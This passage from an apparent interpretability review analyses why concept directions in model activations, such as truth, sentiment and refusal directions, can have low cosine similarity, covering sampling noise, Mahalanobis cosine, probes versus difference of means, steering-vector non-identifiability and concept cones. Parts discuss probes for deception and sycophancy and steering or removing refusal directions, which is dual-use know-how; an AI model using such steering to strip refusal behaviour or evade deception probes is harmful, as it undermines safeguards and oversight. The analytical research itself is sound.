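The supervised model, which learned to classify objects from labels, has a consistent direction for each kind of picture, but these directions barely overlap. In MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, only the directions for dots and spheres clearly overlap. That overlap might not represent number, since three dots or spheres usually also cover more of the picture than two.

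CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, is the only model in the table whose direction for digits clearly resembles the others. SigLIP also learned from captions and showed the same resemblance. Captions may explain the resemblance, because the word "three" can describe both a digit and a hand, even though the images have little in common. But the models also differ in their training data, and Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

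The results also depend on the concept. Directions for the change from dog to horse beat the baseline in 99.3% of comparisons between kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches. Directions for the change from young to old, tested on faces and hands, did so in 94.6%. In both cases, some visual evidence, such as the animal's shape or wrinkled skin, remains when the context changes. Directions for the change from dry to wet beat the baseline in only 18.3% of comparisons. That test used 30 images for each object in each state, compared with 100 for each number and kind of picture, so some of the failures may reflect a lack of data.

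Sonthalia and colleagues also measured transfer, or how accurately a number direction from one kind of picture classified pictures of another kind. They ranked the models by this accuracy and by how consistent their number directions were between kinds of picture. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Directions therefore tend to transfer less well in models where they differ more between kinds of picture, as the family model predicts when the signal is too weak to compensate for a low cosine.

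## Low cosine caused by the measure, the sample or the prompts

Two accurate directions for a concept can have a low cosine even when the model represents the concept with a single direction. The cosine may count dimensions that hardly affect either direction's scores, the samples may be too small, or the example texts may differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Until researchers have ruled out these causes, a low cosine is weak evidence of a family of directions.

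### Weights on dimensions that barely vary

A probe's weight on a dimension affects its scores only if the activations vary along that dimension. Suppose probe A has the weight vector u + a and probe B has u + b, where u has length 1, a and b have length 2, and all three are perpendicular. The ordinary cosine between the probes is 0.2. If the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along u but only 0.01 along a and b, then a contributes about 0.04% of the variance in probe A's scores, and b contributes the same share in probe B's. The two probes therefore classify nearly every example alike.

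Ying and colleagues use a cosine that takes this into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This Mahalanobis cosine is 0.9996 in the example. It would fall to 0.96 if the standard deviation along a and b were 0.1, and to 0.5 if that standard deviation were 0.5.

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

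Ying and colleagues computed this measure for every pair of their truth and lying datasets. They compared it with how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, measured by AUROC. It predicted this transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine, which was near zero for most pairs, including some with almost perfect transfer. They conclude that the apparent dissimilarity of the probes is largely an artefact of thousands of dimensions with little variance.

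They leave the close linear relationship to future theory, but a short calculation explains much of it. If B's own probe separates B's classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a two-valued label. The Mahalanobis cosine r is then roughly the correlation between A's scores and the correct labels. For classes of equal size with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, this gives

AUROC = Φ(√2 × r / √(1 − r²))

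where Φ is the normal probability used earlier. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for r give AUROCs of 0.61, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie on a straight line.

Their simulations also fit this account. They used five kinds of labelled data, from bell-shaped to heavy-tailed and skewed, in 500 to 1,000 dimensions. They trained one probe on each kind and tested other probes at various angles to it. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.957 to 0.999, compared with 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine. The trained probe was a linear discriminant, whose weights are the inverse covariance matrix times the gap between the class averages. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix gives back the gap, so the Mahalanobis cosine is proportional to the gap along the other probe divided by the spread of that probe's scores. It therefore has to predict AUROC well unless the scores have a very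 unusual distribution.

The Mahalanobis cosine therefore measures nearly the same thing as transfer. Computing it requires activations from the new context and a probe trained on that context's labels, and a researcher who has those labels could use them to test the old probe directly.

A high Mahalanobis cosine doesn't rule out a family either. In the earlier family with an ordinary cosine of 0.2, the Mahalanobis cosine on context B is 0.92 when the scatter is 0.1, because the shared component alone separates B's classes well. It drops to 0.45 when the scatter is 0.5. So a real family with a strong signal looks much like a single direction with meaningless weights added. To tell them apart, researchers can remove u from each direction and test what remains in that direction's own context. The remainder will still separate the classes if it is a real specific component, but will perform at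 chance if it is meaningless. The erasure experiments on truth found domain-specific signals of this kind, so the R² of 0.98 doesn't rule them out.

Two probes can also give similar outputs without sharing a mechanism. In a test set where all the true statements are familiar and all the false ones are unfamiliar, a truth probe and a familiarity probe perpendicular to it would give nearly the same scores. Adding popular myths, which are false but familiar, would lower the probes' Mahalanobis cosine without any change in the model or the probes.

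Two probes that classify alike can still have different effects when used for steering. A push of length 1 along u + a moves the activation by 0.45 along u and 0.89 along a. If activations normally have a standard deviation of 0.01 along a, the movement along a is 89 standard deviations, which may take the activation far outside the range where the model's later layers behave normally.

Unequal variance therefore makes a low cosine between trained probes weaker evidence that contexts have separate directions, if the probes transfer well. It doesn't weaken the evidence where transfer fails, as it does for factual truth probes on sycophantic lying. Unequal variance also matters less for differences of means, because a real difference in means can't lie along a direction where the data hardly vary. For example, if two equally large classes have means 2 units apart along some direction, the variance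 along that direction is at least 1.

Reporting the Mahalanobis cosine beside the ordinary one shows whether the angle affects the scores. A stronger penalty on large weights during training can reduce the problem, because a weight on a dimension where activations vary little must be large to have any effect. Ying and colleagues used a weak penalty in their main experiments, which probably allowed more of these large weights.

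### Too few examples

Each estimated direction also contains sampling error. Suppose that the concept shifts activations by a vector of length L, and that individual activations scatter around their averages by σ in each of d dimensions. With n examples per class, the error in the difference of means has an expected squared length of 2dσ²/n. Two independent estimates of the same direction share the shift but not the error, so their cosine is about

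L² / (L² + 2dσ²/n)

With 32 examples per class, 4,096 dimensions, σ = 1 and L = 16, the shift and the error both have a squared length of 256, so the expected cosine between two independent estimates is 0.5. Each estimate has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction. The classes are still 11 standard deviations apart along each estimated direction, so classification is nearly perfect. The table gives calculated values for other sample sizes and for a weaker signal.

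| Examples per class | Cosine if L = 16 | Accuracy if L = 16 | Cosine if L = 4 | Accuracy if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | over 99.9% | 0.02 | 60% |
| 32 | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 0.06 | 69% |
| 128 | 0.80 | over 99.9% | 0.20 | 81% |
| 512 | 0.94 | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 92% |

These numbers would also fit the simple family, with sampling error in place of the specific components. In both cases, all pairs of directions have about the same cosine, and pooling the samples gives a direction closer to the shared part. But a noisy direction classifies new examples from another context as well as new examples from its own, whereas a direction in a family classifies examples from its own context better. This difference is visible only if the signal is weak enough to keep both accuracies below 100%.

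If the activations varied by 1 in only 100 dimensions, which is closer to the effective number in real models, the expected cosine for 32 examples would be 0.98. The term 2dσ²/n is twice the total variance of the activations divided by n, so noise is a problem when this term is large compared with the squared shift. The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the size of the problem, so researchers have to measure it.

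### Split-half agreement as a ceiling

Researchers usually measure split-half agreement. They divide the examples from one context into two halves, extract a direction from each, and take the cosine between the two directions. If two halves of the same context have a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between contexts is not evidence that the contexts differ.

The halves are smaller than the full sample, so their agreement r understates how reproducible the full direction is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

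g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

In the example above, halves of 16 examples have an expected cosine of 1/3, and the formula gives 0.5, which is right for the full 32. If two contexts A and B have exactly the same true direction, the expected cosine between their estimates is

√(g(r_A) × g(r_B))

Dividing an observed cosine by this ceiling estimates the noise-free cosine. An observed cosine of 0.2 becomes 0.4 if both corrected agreements are 0.5, and 0.22 if both are 0.9.

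In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) use these formulas to study sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they collected 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each pair with one pleased and one annoyed message. They chose a layer using ten topics, then repeatedly divided the other fifteen into two groups and compared the directions from each. The table gives the range across three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, using the last token of each message.

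| Language | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 |

In the model with the lowest agreement for Yoruba, 0.10, a logistic regression probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the Yoruba messages correctly. Said and colleagues found above-chance accuracy in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that met their criteria. They conclude that prediction can succeed even when the direction isn't reproducible. They measured accuracy with trained probes but measured agreement using differences of means from other topics, so the comparison isn't exact. An accuracy of 62.5% is far below the near-perfect scores in the puzzle about truth directions.

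The Yoruba agreement of 0.10 corrects to 0.18, and the English values correct to between 0.85 and 0.93. With these values, the ceiling is about 0.4. The expected cosine between the Yoruba and English estimates would be no higher than that even if the model used exactly the same sentiment direction in both languages. A researcher could easily mistake such a low cosine for evidence of a family with one branch per language.

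The cosine between two estimates can exceed the calculated ceiling if they share errors. Said and colleagues also had a model translate the Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back. Directions from the translated messages had a median cosine of 0.76 with directions from the originals, and all fifteen cosines exceeded the ceiling. The translated messages had the same content as the originals, so the errors were not independent.

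How the examples are split also matters. Said and colleagues kept each topic in one half, so that shared topics couldn't raise the agreement between the halves. But if sentiment about food and sentiment about work have partly different directions, this split lowers the agreement, and the difference looks like noise. Different authors also wrote different blocks of topics. Splitting once across topics and once within them, with equal numbers of examples, would separate the effect of these differences from noise.

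High agreement doesn't guarantee that a direction represents the intended concept either. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, averaging over all tokens gave an agreement of 0.94 at one layer, but the direction there had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for message length.

### When more examples close the angle

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on sample size. The study extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as compassion and cruelty. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories showing the concept and 1,000 matching stories showing its opposite, in five languages and ten genres. The results below are medians for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

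| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories per side, a researcher would find two fairly accurate directions more than 60 degrees apart, but with 128 the angle is about 23 degrees. From the cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 at eight stories, the formula for sampling error predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues measured. With 500 stories per side and the matching stories kept together, the cosine reached 0.994, which left almost no difference for a family to explain, at least within this mixture of stories.

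Some concepts need more data than others. Directions converged more slowly when stories about the two opposites used similar words. "Truthfulness versus lying" and "loyalty versus betrayal" were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. Reporting split-half agreement is therefore more important for studies of truth than for studies of most other concepts.

Sampling noise and unequal variance can also combine to lower the cosine. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for a direction that predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. They randomly divided 941 people into two groups and fitted a direction to each group's choices. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but this hardly affected their predictions. Their scores on new choices had a correlation of 0.92, and each predicted the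 second group's choices with about 67% accuracy.

The halves must not overlap. When Eldagla and colleagues instead fitted directions to five random selections of the same people's choices, the average cosine was 0.86. Those selections shared many choices and included choices from everyone, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of how the direction would change with new people.

Sampling noise weakens family claims that rest on a few dozen examples per context. It is a serious alternative explanation for the "Bob" direction in Llama, which had only eight positive examples. It is a poor explanation for the refusal directions in Gemma, because directions from separate small samples had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full pool. Researchers can control for sampling noise by measuring split-half agreement in every context and collecting more examples until that agreement is well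 above the cosine between contexts. If the cosine between contexts then levels off below the noise ceiling, the remaining difference is real, though it may not concern the concept.

### The same prompts, different writers

Researchers increasingly have language models write their examples. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes them. They gave two models identical prompts asking for pairs of responses, one high and one low in some quality, such as confidence. They then extracted directions from the activations of one reward model, a model that scores responses by how much people would like them.

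| Concept | Cosine between writers | Split-half agreement, each writer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.97, 0.94 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0.96, 0.98 |

The average cosine between writers is 0.67, well below the split-half agreement of about 0.95, so noise can't explain the difference. Much of the gap comes from repetition. Its two directions are partly opposed, even though both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. Without repetition, the average is 0.85.

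Scherbakov and colleagues found nearly the same value in a much larger sample. Directions from the stories of their two writers, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a median cosine of about 0.87, yet each direction classified the other writer's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. Changing the language or genre had less effect:

| Stories left out | Stories per side in the group left out | Cosine with direction from the rest |
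|---|---|---|
| One genre | 100 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One language | 200 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One writer | 500 | 0.87 |

The comparison between writers has the most stories and the lowest cosine, which again rules out noise as the main cause. These directions form a family in the simple sense, since each has a shared component and a writer-specific component about 40% as long. But because the contexts are writers, the specific components are more likely to reflect style than subtypes of the concept.

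The wording around the examples also affects the cosine. Scherbakov and colleagues presented each story in five formats, such as plain text or a chat model's reply. The average cosine between formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across the three models, much higher than the 0.37 that Noël found between different framings of one task. One likely reason is that Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over the story's own tokens and used the same format for both sides, so much of the format's effect cancels.

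The remaining change was mostly common to all concepts. Ten dimensions accounted for 71 to 75% of the change between formats. Directions for verbosity and methods of reasoning turned most, while the direction for "comforting versus tormenting" hardly turned. A low cosine between formats is therefore more likely for concepts about how a text is written, which may include some kinds of refusal.

Claims about subtypes are weaker when each subtype comes from its own dataset, because the writers and formats may differ too. The refusal study has this problem, since its categories come from four benchmarks. Comparing split halves doesn't detect it, because both halves come from the same source and share its style. To control for these effects, several writers can produce examples of every subtype in every format. Researchers can then average each subtype's direction over the writers, as Eldagla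 and colleagues recommend, or compare subtypes only within one writer. If the directions for two kinds of lying by one writer are no further apart than those for one kind of lying by two writers, the data give little reason to divide lying into subtypes.

### Probes and differences of means

A probe and a difference of means can diverge even on identical data, and the angle between them also depends on the penalty used to train the probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe a range of directions that runs from a probe to the difference of means:

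w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives more weight to dimensions with little scatter, which produces a good probe. As λ grows, scatter matters less, and the direction approaches that of Δμ.

Suppose the class means differ by 1 along a dimension with variance 1 and by 0.1 along a dimension with variance 0.001. The difference of means is (1, 0.1), and the best probe is proportional to (1, 100), so their cosine is 0.11. The probe is 95% accurate and the difference of means 69%, because the probe relies mostly on the second dimension, where the gap is smaller but the classes overlap less. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, close to the average variance, the probe's direction is almost the difference of means, and its cosine with the best probe is 0.30. Two researchers who train probes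 on the same data can therefore get quite different directions just by choosing different penalties.

Sadeghi and Becker tested which part of this range works best in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers for truthfulness and positive and negative reviews for sentiment. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would look better just because it disturbed the model more. In every model and for both concepts, the best steering direction at their main layer was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though this count also allowed the best regions for probing and steering to coincide.

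The difference of means isn't always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with differences of means in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better. Sycophancy was an exception to the general pattern, with the results reversed. They attribute this partly to differences in the training data. The deception pairs kept the model's words the same and changed only the instruction to be honest or deceptive, whereas the sycophancy pairs kept the user's claim the same and changed the reply.

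The two studies also set steering strength differently. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that one unit covers the distance between the class averages, measured along that direction. A probe with a cosine of 0.1 to the difference of means therefore gets a push only a tenth as long as the difference of means gets. On this scale, a probe can look like a poor steering direction mainly because its push is short.

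Differences in method weaken family claims that compare directions from different papers, or that treat a good detector and a good steering direction as two members of one family. Researchers therefore need to use the same method and the same penalty in every context. When only probe weights are available, multiplying them by the covariance of the activations can recover the difference of means. In the example, multiplying (1, 100) by the variances 1 and 0.001 gives (1, 0.1). The conversion is exact only for an ideal discriminant probe, and both directions have to come from the same layer. They may not if one was chosen for detection and the other for steering, since Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can be well before the best layer for detection.

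## Different directions that do the same work

A low cosine between two directions for a concept can also reflect a real difference without a family of subtypes or contexts behind it. Two steering vectors may differ only in a component that has no effect on later layers, so they produce the same output. Statisticians would call the steering vector non-identifiable, because the output can't determine which of the two is correct. Alternatively, the model may represent the concept redundantly, in two separate parts of the activation that are each enough to detect it.

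### Components that later layers ignore

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* starts from a linear approximation. Adding αv to the activation changes the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, by about

αJ(x)v

Here J(x) is the Jacobian for the text x, a matrix that gives the rate at which each token's logit changes as the activation moves along each dimension. If J(x)n = 0 for some vector n, then J(x)(v + n) = J(x)v, so adding n or any multiple of it to v doesn't change the effect. The paper's Proposition 1 therefore states that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

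Suppose an activation has three components and later layers don't use the third. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) then have exactly the same effect, although their cosine is −0.6. Unused components can therefore make the cosine negative, which the simple family can't do.

The proposition requires a vector n that has no effect on later layers, and nothing guarantees that one exists. The Jacobian has one column per dimension and a row for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so every direction could affect the output. The Jacobian also changes with the text, and n would need to have no effect whatever the text is. It is more plausible that many directions have very small effects. Vectors that differ only along those directions would be interchangeable at ordinary steering strengths.

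Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the weaker claim in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. In 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, they measured how sharply the model's loss on one target token curves as the steering vector changes. Curvature along the most sensitive direction was 50 to 3,727 times that along the least sensitive one they estimated. The change in loss due to curvature grows with the square of the step length, so a step along the least sensitive direction would have to be 7 to 61 times as long to produce the same change.

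They also found that a high cosine doesn't guarantee that two vectors behave alike. Removing the 15 most sensitive directions from a steering vector usually kept its cosine with the original above 0.974, but lowered the upper limit on the curvature along the vector by a median factor of four.

Non-identifiability can explain equal steering but not equal detection, because a probe's score can depend on components that later layers ignore.

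### What perpendicular additions show

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors* tested the proposition in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each steering vector v was a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. Classifiers scored the trait in the steered texts, and the paper treated two vectors as equivalent if their texts' average scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

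| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| v against v plus a random perpendicular vector, average of 10 | 0.06–0.19 |
| The same, average of 50 | 0.08–0.29 |
| v against the first principal component of the same activations | 0.005–0.25 |
| v against v plus a perpendicular vector, largest values in a test of several kinds of prompt | about 0.7 |

The values in the first row are close to what chance would give. With 100 texts in each group, even two identical vectors would show a difference of about 0.11 on average. But this test always keeps v at full strength. If the added vector is as long as v, the sum still has a cosine of 0.71 with v, and a shorter one gives a higher cosine. The result shows that steering with v still works when another vector is added, but not that a vector at a wide angle to v has the same effect.

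The added vector seems to affect the model's output. When it was as long as v, it moved the logits 54 to 105% as far as v did. If it lay in the Jacobian's null space (the set of directions with no effect), it would barely move them. Some of the movement may be an equal shift in every token's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The paper instead emphasizes that the movement was only 47 to 73% of the distance between the logits under v and those under an unrelated random vector. Independent effects alone would produce such a ratio, because replacing v with a random vector removes one effect and adds another. By Pythagoras, the distance should then be the square root of the sum of their squares. This formula, applied to the paper's figures, predicts the distance to within 7% in nine of ten cases and within 15% in the other.

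The comparison with principal components is more relevant to the puzzle, because its cosines range from −0.54 to 0.32. For sentiment in Llama, v and the principal component had a cosine of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could have returned the opposite vector. If the component makes texts more positive, its opposite should make them more negative, and they can't both match v unless their effects are small. To know whether v and the component have the same substantial effect or both have little effect, we would need the effect of v relative to unsteered text, on the same scale.

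The paper estimates that later layers ignore 86 to 94% of the activation space, but it does this by counting the dimensions along which 200 activations barely vary, rather than by using the Jacobian. Since 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions, at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused regardless of what the later layers ignore. The published percentages also don't follow from the paper's formula, which gives 98.6% for Llama's effective rank of 57, not the published 94%.

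In the last test, the paper varied the topic and genre of the prompts and found mostly small differences. The differences of about 0.7 occurred for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used for extraction. The paper attributes them to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which should make a given difference look smaller. The paper's stated limits include its small range of models, layers and traits, its reliance on a linear approximation, and the unverified link between low variance and the null space.

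### Equal averages and unequal layers

Other studies provide stronger examples of different vectors with similar effects. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted steering vectors with seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types worked on average and none was clearly best. However, the effects varied widely between inputs and were often the opposite of what was intended. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore affect different inputs, whereas the proposition requires them to have the same effect on every input.

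Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activation differences of individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. If those differences varied only in ignored components, we would expect this to matter less.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that a vector from one question set, BBH, also worked on another, MMLU, even though the vectors from the two sets were not aligned. It concludes that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. But each vector was measured at its own layer, and in Gemma-3 12B the BBH vector came from an early one. The layers in between could turn a change along the BBH vector into a change along the MMLU vector, so we can't tell from their cosine whether the two effects are separate.

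Two directions that have the same effect in one context may have different effects in another, depending on why they were equivalent. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) calls a steering direction identifiable if it corresponds to a unique underlying concept, apart from its scale and the order in which a method lists the concepts. It predicts that non-identifiable directions may work on familiar data and fail on new data. This can happen if n has no effect on later layers in the original context but does affect them in the new one. If n has no effect on them in any context, v and v + n always remain equivalent.

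### A concept carried more than once

Suppose that in every context the concept shifts activations by 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, a and b. If activations within each class have a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, either a or b alone is enough to classify 97.7% of examples correctly. Both directions transfer perfectly between contexts, though their cosine is zero and neither is a child of the other.

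Redundancy alone doesn't make directions from different contexts diverge. The difference of means here points along a + b in every context, so any two such directions have a cosine of 1. Something else has to make the extraction method weight a more heavily in one context and b more heavily in another. Unequal scatter is enough to do this for trained probes. If examples from context A scatter by 0.25 along a and by 1 along b, and examples from context B do the reverse, the best probes have weights (16, 1) and (1, 16), with a cosine of 0.12. Each probe is 98% accurate in its own context and about 70% accurate in the other, although the concept shifts examples in both contexts the same way.

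Comparing differences of means as well as probes would therefore help to distinguish redundant directions from a family of directions. The refusal directions in Gemma are differences of means, so redundancy alone can't explain the low cosine similarities between them.

Redundancy is also hard to establish because any vector can be written as a sum of perpendicular parts. If two parts, a and b, always vary together, calling them two copies of the concept is equivalent to calling a + b one copy. Redundancy is a property of the model, rather than of how we split the vector, only if the parts can vary separately or if later layers can use one without the other.

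Removal tests provide evidence about the second possibility. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction was enough to change a model's output language, but removing that direction didn't fully suppress the language, particularly for Spanish. The paper interprets this as partial redundancy. However, an imprecise direction would give the same result, because removing it would leave part of the true shift in place.

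*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) is evidence against extensive redundancy, at least for reasoning. It trained three mutually perpendicular steering vectors at each of two neighbouring layers, and each new vector gave lower accuracy than the one before. If the model had several equally good copies of the same signal, accuracy should have stayed level until the copies ran out. The decline fits a model that responds mainly along one direction. The squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any one direction can't add up to more than 1, so if the first vector has a cosine of 0.9 with that direction, the next can have at most 0.44.

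### Cones and independence

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes sets of directions that all have the same effect. Take N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N of length 1 and form every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero

If every direction in this set affects the behaviour in the way the concept should, the set is a concept cone. Its edges are 90 degrees apart, so any two directions inside it have a cosine similarity of at least zero.

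A cone alone doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms. Suppose the effect of a push depends only on its component along one direction, g. As with the truth directions, g could lie midway between five perpendicular vectors, and a push along any direction in their cone would then move the model towards the concept.

The paper therefore introduces a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the activations' cosine with the other at any layer considered. Two perpendicular directions, v and r, can fail this test. If a later layer adds as much of r as the activation has of v, removing v before that layer also reduces the amount of r after it. The paper reports several directions that affect refusal and have little influence on one another.

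The condition is about how strongly each direction is present, not what later layers do with it. Two independent directions can still be inputs to a single computation, as the five vectors around g are if no layer mixes them.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for cones of truth directions. They asked models whether simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals were true, and trained cones with one to five dimensions. They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often removing a direction turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

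| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger models have truth cones with at least five dimensions, while the smaller models' cones have fewer. But the directions they tested were less varied than this suggests, because they drew the coefficients evenly from the nonnegative range, which favours the middle of the cone. In five dimensions, a direction drawn this way typically has a cosine of about 0.87 with the cone's centre and about 0.75 with another such direction. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence about directions near the cone's edges.

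The training may also have found directions for answering "yes". It rewarded vectors that changed "no" to "yes" when added on false statements and "yes" to "no" when removed on true ones. A direction that represents agreement, regardless of truth, would do both. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish these directions from ones that represent truth, because "no" would then be the right answer for true statements.

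The term "concept cone" has a second meaning. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines it as the set of all nonnegative combinations of dictionary entries, such as SAE latents, that represent different concepts. In an image model, one direction in this cone might combine a lot of "striped" with a little "grass". Moving across this cone changes which concepts are present, whereas moving across a refusal cone should leave the concept the same.

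A family can form both kinds of cone at once. Every nonnegative combination of u + s_A and u + s_B contains the shared component u, so each one pushes towards the concept. But each edge also has its own meaning, because it belongs to a particular context. Finding a cone therefore doesn't count against a family. Researchers would have to check whether its edges correspond to contexts, and whether they reappear when training is repeated. The second check matters for dictionaries too, because very different SAE dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, as Rocchi and colleagues stress.

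### Three sets of predictions

The three accounts can give the same cosine, but they make different predictions about experiments.

| | Family | Ignored components | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between contexts | falls with the cosine when the signal is weak | steering transfers fully if later layers ignore the components everywhere | each direction works in every context, unless the scatter differs |
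| Difference between two directions | reflects their contexts | has no effect on the output | contains nothing about the context |
| Removing part of the concept | without the shared component, directions work at home but don't transfer | without the effective part, neither vector steers | without one copy, the other still works in every context |

In a family with a cosine of 0.2, removing all of A's direction leaves 98% of the length of B's shift, so B's direction survives much as a redundant copy would. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers have to remove the shared component instead, then extract new directions and test whether they still transfer.

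The accounts can also all be true at once. Suppose the shift in each context is u₁ + u₂ + s + n, where u₁ and u₂ are redundant copies of the shared part, s is specific to the context, and n is a trace of the prompt format that later layers ignore. If all four parts have the same length and are perpendicular, and s and n in one context are perpendicular to those in another, the cosine between the two contexts' shifts is 0.5. When the signal is strong, transfer between contexts survives removing u₁ but stops if u₂ is removed too. Pushing along s has an effect only in its own context, and pushing along n has no effect in any context.

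Explaining the truth results seems to require such a mixture. Of the three accounts, only the family account can explain why Ying and colleagues' domain-specific directions didn't transfer after the general ones were removed, or why factual truth probes fail on sycophantic lying. But the successive perpendicular directions fit redundancy better than they fit a tree.

Joad and colleagues' steering results in Gemma suggest that the differences between refusal directions matter. The vectors produced different styles of refusal, and different refusal rates at moderate strengths, which wouldn't happen if they differed only in components that don't affect the model's output. The refusal sets also share latents, but this doesn't help to choose between the family and redundancy accounts, since both predict it.

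Ignored components are a better candidate explanation for why the optimized and difference-of-means vectors for chain-of-thought faithfulness had comparable effects despite being nearly perpendicular. Redundancy could also explain this. Comparing the shifts that the vectors cause in later layers would help distinguish the two explanations. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* made this kind of comparison for vectors added at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most produced similar average shifts at the final layer. If two nearly perpendicular vectors at the same layer differ only in ignored components, their final shifts should be almost identical on every input, and deleting the small part they have in common should eliminate both effects. Redundant copies should each keep their effect after that deletion.
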